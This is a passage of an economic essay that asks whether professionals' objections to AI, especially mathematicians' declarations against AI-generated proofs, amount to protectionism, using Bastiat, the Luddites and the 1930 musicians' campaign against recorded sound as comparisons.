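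Amazon's customers share some of this work, since the first readers of a book can warn the rest. Mathematicians can't rely on a crowd like this because few people can judge a specialised paper. Even when a proof assistant has confirmed a proof, someone has to decide whether it is interesting. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, strain on reviewing was among the concerns that young mathematicians shared most widely, whatever their general opinion of AI. One respondent wanted journals to reject papers whose authors can't submit a video lecture explaining them. This would help reviewers and make authors do some of the work that AI now lets them skip.

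Open-source software projects are vulnerable because anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers, often volunteers, have to decide whether to accept it. METR's study of AI-written changes showed that automatic tests can't make all of these decisions for them. If proposals double while the maintainers' free time stays the same, users may wait longer for repairs. But METR didn't count how many proposals projects receive, so its study doesn't measure how overloaded maintainers are. A shortage of reviewers also doesn't always lead to worse software. The company studied by He and colleagues didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes.

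### Who will learn to judge the machine's work?

Beginners learn a profession partly by doing its easier tasks. If AI does those tasks more cheaply, employers may hire fewer beginners, and the beginners they do hire may hand the tasks to AI. Some years later, fewer people would have enough experience to notice a subtle mistake in a contract or a program, so more mistakes would reach the public.

An individual employer has little reason to train beginners. It has to pay for slow work, and a beginner may leave for a competitor as soon as they become useful. Each company would rather hire experienced people that another company has trained. If every company does this, the supply of experienced people runs out, and customers suffer as well.

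Some evidence supports the early steps. One young mathematician told Brandenberger and colleagues that their first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do these easily, but the project taught the young mathematician a lot and gave them a mentor for the rest of their doctorate. American companies have also been hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, though it is unclear how much of this AI has caused.

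The evidence that people lose skills is weaker. Jo and Raghavan cite research suggesting that people may do creative work less well once they no longer have AI's help. Saeema Ahmed-Kristensen, who directs the DIGIT Lab at Exeter, told Dezeen that relying too much on AI could leave even experienced professionals less able to think critically under pressure, but the lab's survey asked creative workers for their opinions and didn't test their abilities. A temporary decline in a skill is also different from never learning it.

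A shortage of experienced people would take a long time to appear. Suppose people work for 40 years and need ten to become good judges of other people's work. If a fifth fewer start each year, the number of good judges doesn't fall for the first ten years. It is down by about 7 percent after 20 years and by the full fifth after 40. Any shortage caused by the drop in hiring since ChatGPT's release would therefore hardly show before 2032, so its absence today is weak evidence against the warning.

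Expertise can disappear faster if experienced people leave too, as when research on foliations died out. It can also matter less if machines become reliable enough to check each other's work. Professions can also decide to keep training people. The respondent whose first paper began with tedious calculations wants supervisors to give doctoral students suitable small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. Universities already teach this way, by having students solve thousands of exercises whose answers their teachers know. Such training is difficult to fund in professions where beginners have always learned on the job.

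### What outsiders gain

Outsiders gain most obviously from cheap translation. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users. At the 10 cents a word that Belgian agencies paid freelancers, this would cost 100 billion euros a month, so people would never have bought most of it from a translator. The word count measures how much people use the service but not how much it helps them, because a word in a menu counts the same as a word in a lease.

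Even in hospitals and courts, people who don't use a machine often wait a long time for a human translator or interpreter. Martos and colleagues note that professional translations of hospital documents commonly take several days, by which time a family may have gone home with instructions they can't read. Austin reports in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (2026) that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI in medical interpreting, cites evidence that patients understand more with any language assistance than with makeshift efforts.

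Whether a machine translation helps depends on how good it is and what the reader would otherwise have had. A Spanish-speaking family in Seattle would probably be better off with a machine translation of hospital instructions today than a professional one later in the week. A Somali-speaking family might be safer asking an interpreter over the phone if the machine translation is less accurate in Somali, since a wrong instruction can do more harm than none. If the hospital used the same system for everyone, Spanish-speaking patients would gain and Somali-speaking patients might lose, and an average over all patients would hide this.

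People who can't program also gain from being able to make their own software. A teacher can describe a timetable problem to an AI and get a small program that solves it. This gain is probably large but hard to measure, because the teacher doesn't buy or sell anything and may never show the program to anyone else. Surveys of professional programmers don't measure it either. The teacher may not notice a fault in the program. If the fault only affects their own timetable, the loss falls on them alone, but if the program also stores pupils' records and leaves them open to strangers, the pupils are harmed too.

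Solutions to mathematical problems can help people who have never heard of them, though often much later. A column in the Taipei Times gives two examples. Number theory, which the ancient Greeks studied, is now crucial to the cryptography that protects digital commerce, and Ingrid Daubechies's work on wavelets in the late 1980s contributed to modern image compression. Most of AI's major proofs are only months old, so nobody can yet measure how much they benefit the public. New algorithms may be useful sooner than proofs about prime numbers, but an algorithm that is faster in theory must also run faster on real computers before it can, for example, speed up deliveries.

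## Whether the objections are protectionism

Protectionism means restricting competition to preserve producers' income or position at the expense of the people who use the product. Producers who lose customers to a cheaper rival often ask the government to restrict that rival, and usually claim that doing so would benefit everyone. If the professions' objections to AI are only protectionism, the public has little reason to act on them.

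### Candlemakers and mathematicians

In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in *The Petition of the Manufacturers of Candles*, imagined candlemakers complaining to parliament that the sun was a foreign rival flooding the market with cheap light. They wanted a law ordering everyone to close their shutters, curtains and skylights. They argued that France would then burn more tallow, so farmers would raise more cattle, and that more ships would hunt whales for oil.

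In Bastiat's satire, candlemakers ask for a law requiring everyone to close their shutters against the sun, but don't mention that everyone else would have to pay for light they now get free. Bastiat was mocking deputies who kept out cheap foreign goods. In his example, an orange from Lisbon costs half as much as one from Paris because the Portuguese sun provides heat that Paris growers have to pay for, so half of the orange is a free gift. Deputies who refuse a gift that is half free should, by their own logic, also refuse sunlight, which is entirely free. AI can now supply a translation or a book cover for very little, and an illustrator who wants the law to prevent this seems to be making the same request as the candlemakers.

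Bastiat, in *That Which Is Seen and that Which Is Not Seen* (1850), explained why such requests persuade people. The first effect of a law or a habit is easy to see, while later effects emerge gradually and go unnoticed. When a publisher generates a cover instead of paying an illustrator 500 dollars, everyone can see the illustrator's loss, but hardly anyone notices that the publisher spends the money on something else, perhaps printing a book it couldn't otherwise have afforded. In the essay's chapter *Machinery*, Bastiat responds to the popular cry "A curse on machines!" by saying that it curses the human spirit.

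The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, applied Bastiat's distinction to the Fields medallists' declaration the day after it appeared. He rejects its most cynical readings and admits to a similar discomfort, because much of his own status depends on ways of thinking that economists may soon leave to AI. But he expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits, most of which economists can't yet foresee.

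The medallists wrote that the outcome for mathematics will largely depend on the people who control AI. Cowen thinks it depends more on how well mathematicians adapt. If filling the gaps in people's understanding is important, mathematicians can reward it with jobs, pay and prestige, even when an AI has already proved the theorem.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks understanding is bound to suffer, but what AI companies do can matter as well as what mathematicians do. A mathematics department can hire someone to explain proofs, but the company decides whether that person gets a readable argument with citations or 17 million lines of code. Cowen also finds the complaints "oddly early" and recommends patience. But the Leiden group had started work a year before, and a postdoc with a two-year contract can't wait ten years to see how things turn out.

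Another economist, Joshua Gans (2026), was puzzled in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians had offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, without excluding computers, and then mourned when an AI apparently solved one. Nobody wrote an open letter mourning Grigori Perelman's solution to another of the seven in 2002. Gans adds that people had worked on these problems for decades, so any benefits of the search should already have arrived. Anyone who wants the experience of solving one can still ignore the answer and try.

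A prize for solutions doesn't prove that its sponsors most want solutions. A teacher who offers a prize for the best essay on *Hamlet* doesn't need more essays on *Hamlet*. Rewarding solutions made sense while they nearly always came with new ideas, because a solution is easier to recognise than understanding. Perelman's proof contained new ideas that other mathematicians spent several years working through. That was one proof, whereas OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in a day. Gans also writes that nobody complained before a solution appeared, but the *Leiden Declaration* had objected in June to companies using mathematical problems to advertise their products. Gans is right, however, that mathematicians had set a target that a company could hit without giving them what they wanted.

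Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, makes this point from inside the profession in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but universities judge postdocs by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. Doğan writes that it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan is also not surprised that companies have their own goals, and thinks the 25 medallists wasted a chance to use their influence to change what mathematicians reward.

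Doğan's criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the medallists' worry. A system that already rewarded publishing too many papers will work even worse when papers take almost no effort to write. Changing it would also be a poor way to protect established mathematicians, since they already have long publication lists. It is therefore hard to accuse those who propose the change, such as Etingof and Gerovitch at MIT, of protecting their own interests.

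The other response in the same post is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, but today anyone can do it with GPS, and nobody mourns the lost skill. Nguyen thinks that if AI solves famous problems easily, it will show they never needed exceptional human ingenuity.

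The comparison works for people who want to use a theorem, as a captain wants to know where the ship is. It works less well for people who want to understand why the theorem is true. GPS gives the captain everything the old methods did, but an unreadable proof gives a mathematician only part of what a readable one would. Nguyen's employer sells AI, but that is no better a reason to dismiss the comparison than a mathematician's salary is to dismiss the medallists' argument.

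### Weavers and machine breakers

Bastiat's reasoning suggests that a machine's unseen benefits will make up for the visible losses. The British cotton industry is a good test of this because machines first enriched its weavers and then ruined them.

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795 it took 300. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes the golden age this brought for weavers, who worked at home on handlooms and now had plenty of cheap yarn. Many spinners who had lost their work took up weaving. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but they didn't try to stop them again, and many economists came to think that every new machine would be as painless.

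Then factories began to use power looms. Handloom weavers in the cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 but less than 100 in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine. Acemoglu and Johnson find that their pay more than halved in real terms too. Power looms created few new jobs, so this time the displaced workers had few other jobs to move into.

The power loom's unseen benefits did arrive, but many went to people other than the weavers. Buyers gained because the price of cloth fell as power looms spread, as Allen notes in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*. But real wages in Britain as a whole stayed largely flat while the economy boomed, according to a summary by the Stone Center (2026) at MIT. Acemoglu and Johnson think that prosperity became more widely shared only after about 1850, when a weaver who had been 20 in 1806 would have been at least 64.

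Even David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the demand for labour, then took this back in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress persuaded him, though nobody has found direct evidence that it did. E. P. Thompson claimed that the weavers' trade disappeared because weavers died, some of them early, and no new people joined. Other historians have contested this, as the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* explains, but Acemoglu and Johnson consider it beyond dispute that weavers' pay collapsed.

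Binfield (2004) argues in *Writings of the Luddites* that the Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1817, objected to particular uses of technology, despite their current reputation for hating it. Knitters in Nottinghamshire complained that employers used wide frames to make shoddy stockings and hired people who hadn't completed the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. They also wanted their pay restored to its earlier level, but public negotiations in December 1811 failed. According to Klein on History.com, many textile workers would have accepted the machines in return for a share of the profits, but their attempts to negotiate pensions and minimum wages failed.

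These demands would have affected other people differently. Enforcing the apprenticeship rule would have kept cheaper workers out and made stockings more expensive. Sharing the profits with workers would have kept stockings cheap and cost only the employers.

The government sent soldiers and spies against the Luddites. National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* recounts that a commission in York sentenced 17 of them to death in January 1813. Some Luddites did win concessions on wages and on the use of machines, but these fell far short of compensating them for the loss of their trade. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 250,000 around 1800 to 7,000 around 1860.

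### Musicians against recorded sound

American theatre musicians lost their work to a machine more than a century later, and their union was unusually frank about its tactics. Many of their jobs had come from an earlier technology, silent film, which needed live music. The union's president, Joseph Weber, estimated that cinema had increased the number of theatre musicians at least tenfold.

Films with recorded sound spread after 1927. Weber's *President's Report to Boston Convention* (International Musician, 1930) shows musicians' theatre jobs falling from 19,250 to 13,860 in a year. *The Birth of the Talkies* cites a later government estimate that 9,885 theatre musicians, about half the total, lost their jobs within two years. The American Federation of Musicians' history of the union puts the number at about 22,000, but this must be too high or cover a longer period, since only about 20,000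 people had such jobs in 1928.

In 1930 the union launched a newspaper advertising campaign against "canned music". One advertisement showed a robot feeding instruments into a meat grinder, and in another the union asked every lover of music to help rescue art "from debasement". Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts the cost at more than $500,000. By then theatre musicians were together earning about $280,000 a week less than a year earlier, so the campaign cost roughly two weeks of their lost pay.

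Weber told the delegates that the advertisements were about art because the union needed the public's sympathy and couldn't have won it by appealing "merely from the viewpoint of our own interests". People would have replied, he said, that workers always resist machines in vain. Weber may well have believed that recorded music was worse, and he quoted letters from people who missed the orchestras, including someone in Maine who hadn't entered a theatre for two years. But cinemas were doing 30 percent more business in mid-1929 than a year earlier, so most of the audience evidently didn't mind enough to stay away.

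The musicians also tried to force theatres to employ them. In May 1929 the union in San Francisco sued to stop local theatres from using sound equipment unless they also hired an organist or an orchestra. The suit failed. If it had succeeded, audiences would probably have paid more for tickets to support musicians whom the films no longer needed.

The union had more success when its members withheld their own work. It twice banned them from making records in the 1940s, because radio stations and jukeboxes were using records in place of live players (*Sound Work*, 2013). Its new president, James Petrillo, told senators in 1943 that a musician who makes records "makes a machine that destroys himself", according to the broadcasters' association (NAB, 1943). The union won a royalty on records, which went into a fund for displaced musicians. The historian James Kraft, whose book is reviewed in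 H-Soz-Kult's *A New Sound of Music*, says no union had made employers pay into such a fund before.

Record companies gave in because they needed musicians to make new records. AI companies that have already trained a model on people's work are in a stronger position, because existing image generators would work as well as they do today even if every illustrator stopped drawing.

Compensation also came late, and Kraft describes it as partial. A pianist who lost a theatre job in 1930 had to wait more than ten years for the fund. Meanwhile, studios saved money, composers found work in Hollywood, and many theatres hired a second projectionist. Blind people could now enjoy films, but deaf people could no longer follow them, and deaf clubs asked the studios for captions. Deaf people's loss of access was probably the clearest loss to the audience, and it was unrelated to the debasement of music.

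### Four questions

The Luddites and the musicians each made several demands, which deserve different verdicts. Four questions help to sort such demands:

- Does it restrict what buyers may have?
- Would compensation satisfy the objector?
- Does it concern the use of the objector's own work?
- Does it point to an external loss?

The candlemakers wanted to restrict everyone's use of daylight, even though the sun used none of their work and sunlight harmed nobody outside their trade. They would presumably have withdrawn the petition if they had been paid enough each year. These answers together are the clearest sign of protectionism, but no single one settles the matter.

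A demand that restricts buyers may still be justified, as food safety laws are, but it needs a reason other than the seller's income.

The question about compensation separates complaints about lost income from other complaints. A complaint that money would settle can still be a good one, but compensating people often costs less than protecting their market. Suppose publishers buy 1,000 covers a year at 500 dollars each, and AI can supply equally good ones for 20 dollars each. Publishers would save 480,000 dollars a year by switching. Illustrators would lose 500,000 dollars in fees but might earn 300,000 from other work in the time this frees, leaving them 200,000 worse off. A ban on AI covers would therefore cost publishers 480,000 dollars to save illustrators 200,000. If publishers instead used AI and paid the illustrators 200,000 dollars, the illustrators would lose no money and publishers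 would be 280,000 better off than under a ban.

Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. But publishers have no reason to pay the 200,000 dollars unless someone makes them. Cheap cloth may have been worth far more to its buyers than the weavers lost, but the weavers weren't compensated. It is also hard to know whether compensation would satisfy someone, because a person who says no sum would be enough may be bargaining.

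People can claim too much as their own work. An illustrator who made a particular picture did not invent watercolour painting, and a mathematician who proves a theorem relies on thousands of earlier ones.

Of the reasons for objecting to automation, losses to people outside the profession are the easiest to abuse. Weber's speech shows how easily a campaign for jobs can turn into a campaign for culture. But a self-interested claim can still be true. The men who trimmed woollen cloth by hand in Yorkshire stood to gain from saying that machines did it worse, and Binfield confirms that the machines couldn't match their quality.

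| Demand | Restricts buyers? | Would compensation satisfy the objector? | Concerns the objector's own work? | Points to an external loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on AI work | Yes | Some objectors | Not usually | Sometimes, such as harmful mistranslations |
| Quota of human workers | Yes, mainly through higher prices | Often | No | Sometimes, such as fewer trained beginners |
| Disclosure of AI use | No | No | No | Sometimes, such as undetected errors |
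| Consent and payment for training | Slightly, if AI becomes worse or costs more | Those who mainly want payment | Yes | Not usually |
| Credit for humans only | No | Not usually | Partly | Yes, if nobody answers for mistakes |
| Slower announcements | Briefly | No | Partly, when citations are missing | Yes, if others must check and explain rushed results |

### Bans and quotas

A law against AI-generated book covers would be protectionism. Publishers and readers would lose more than illustrators gained, and a machine-made cover harms nobody outside the trade. The professions' main documents contain no comparable demand. Neither the Leiden document nor the Fields medallists advocate banning AI from mathematics, though a few individuals, such as Weinreich, oppose any use of it there.

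Private bans are different because they leave people free to buy elsewhere. A convention can keep AI images out of its artists' area, just as a bakery can refuse to sell factory bread, and many visitors may come because of the rule.

A narrow ban can also be justified when there is good evidence of harm. The system that Martos and colleagues tested in Seattle made potentially harmful errors in most sections of its Somali translations, so a hospital using it would have good reason to forbid unchecked translations into Somali. Translators would profit from the rule, but the evidence for it comes from a blind comparison. The case for the rule weakens as systems improve.

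Some people reject AI as a whole. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) calls this a moral panic, which sociologists define as public outrage far out of proportion to the actual harm. Luccioni and LaCroix's main reason is that "AI" covers many different things. Huge chatbots and small programs that look for breast cancer in medical images, for example, differ greatly in what they cost and whom they affect. Fighting all of it at once, they argue, lets the companies behind particular harms escape attention. They also argue that company leaders encourage the panic, because a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful and valuable.

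They still treat the professions' strikes and copyright lawsuits as responses to real problems, and find it understandable that artists reject AI when they are losing work, facing pressure to use it, and risking their reputations if anyone suspects that they did. They want governments to enforce existing laws on negligence, copyright and consumer protection, and to write new ones for particular uses rather than general rules for "AI". They also warn that strict licensing could protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors, so protectionism might benefit those companies as well as programmers and artists.

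Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is strong against a law that restricts "AI" without saying which kind, but weaker as a description of what angry people think. The artists' online communities that ban AI images but accept chatbots can tell the two apart, and an illustrator who tells a survey that they hate AI probably means image generators. Luccioni and LaCroix also don't measure whether the outrage exceeds the harm, which they would have to do to show that it is a panic.

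Quotas are protectionism in nearly every case. The San Francisco musicians wanted theatres to pay for an orchestra whether or not audiences wanted one, and a rule that publishers must commission half their covers from people would work the same way. The best argument for a quota is that beginners need practice if there are to be experienced translators in 20 years. But a government can pay for traineeships directly, and taxpayers can then see what they cost.

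A profession can also protect itself by restricting who may join, as the Nottinghamshire knitters wanted. The Leiden drafters instead encourage mathematicians to welcome researchers from other fields and make it easier for them to take part. They also want governments to pay for public laboratories and computers, so that mathematicians depend less on companies. This would not keep anyone out of the profession, but taxpayers may reasonably ask what they would get for their money.

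### Disclosure, consent and payment

Asking people to disclose their use of AI is not protectionism, because it does not stop anyone from reading a paper or buying a picture. Some customers will prefer work by people once they know the difference, but then artists gain because customers chose their work. The Leiden drafters want every mathematics paper to include a section listing the tools its authors used. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the EU has required AI providers to mark generated content since August 2026.

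A disclosure rule can still be enforced unfairly. Luccioni and LaCroix report that writers have lost book deals over suspicions of AI use, and that some detection programs are biased against people who aren't native speakers. It is reasonable to ask a novelist for a truthful statement, but not to cancel a contract based on a program's estimate. Readers also learn very little from a label that covers both a spelling check and a generated chapter, and such a label mostly helps writers who want to discredit their rivals.

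Bastiat's comparison fails when applied to demands for consent and payment. The sun would shine if nobody had ever made a candle, but today's image generators couldn't exist without millions of pictures, many of them by the illustrators they compete with. People who want a say in how a company uses their work are asking for something most sellers already have. The Leiden drafters want publishing agreements to let mathematicians keep their papers out of training data, which wouldn't stop anyone from reading the papers. Asking for such a right isn't protectionist, though whether the law should grant it is a difficult question.

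Whether a demand for payment is protectionist depends partly on the form of payment. A licence fee pays an illustrator because a company used that illustrator's pictures. One American artist proposed a tax on AI art. If the money went to all illustrators, the tax would work like a tariff, because it would make a rival product more expensive and pay illustrators whether or not the model was trained on their work. The musicians' fund fell between the two. Record companies paid a royalty on music that union members had played, but the fund also supported musicians who had lost work and played on none of the records.

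Some objectors may complain about consent when their real concern is competition. If an illustrator would still want to ban a generator trained only on licensed pictures, they are asking for protection from competition, unless they can point to some other harm. Merely refusing to use the generator doesn't restrict anyone else.

### Credit and announcements

The Leiden drafters want credit and responsibility to remain with people. This isn't protectionism in the economic sense, because nobody loses access to a proof because of the names on it. The demand that people take responsibility is also well founded, since somebody has to answer for a paper's mistakes.

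The case for giving credit only to people is weaker. Under this rule, a mathematician who signs a proof that an AI found can get recognition for work they didn't do. That protects the standing of mathematicians, unless the paper says clearly what the AI contributed. For screenwriters, a similar rule is mainly about pay. It makes human writing more expensive for studios but doesn't stop competitors from making films without writers, so it is closer to wage bargaining than to a ban.

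Asking AI companies to announce results more slowly is reasonable when it means following the rules mathematicians set for themselves. The Leiden drafters accept press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review, not a replacement. If OpenAI spent an extra month on the write-up and citations that the medallists find lacking, readers would get the theorem a month later, and volunteers would have less to repair. A delay could do harm if the result were, for example, a better way to dispatch ambulances, but the company could then release the method immediately and publicize it later.

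The medallists' declaration can also be read as making a much bigger demand. Tao and the other medallists write that companies harm mathematics by trying to solve its problems as a benchmark, and that the companies must address this urgently, but they don't say how. If they want companies to leave open problems unsolved so that people can learn from working on them, they are asking everyone else to go without solutions that would be nearly free. That would be closer to protectionism than any other demand in the mathematicians' two declarations.

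Such a restriction would be justified only if losing the understanding were worse than losing the results. So far the evidence that it would be worse is mostly about how mathematicians learned in the past. Open problems also haven't run out, since OpenAI failed to solve most of those it tried before its October release. A more modest request would be for companies not to work on a doctoral student's registered thesis problem for three years. That would still protect a producer from competition, but it would delay very few theorems and give the student time to learn how to prove them.
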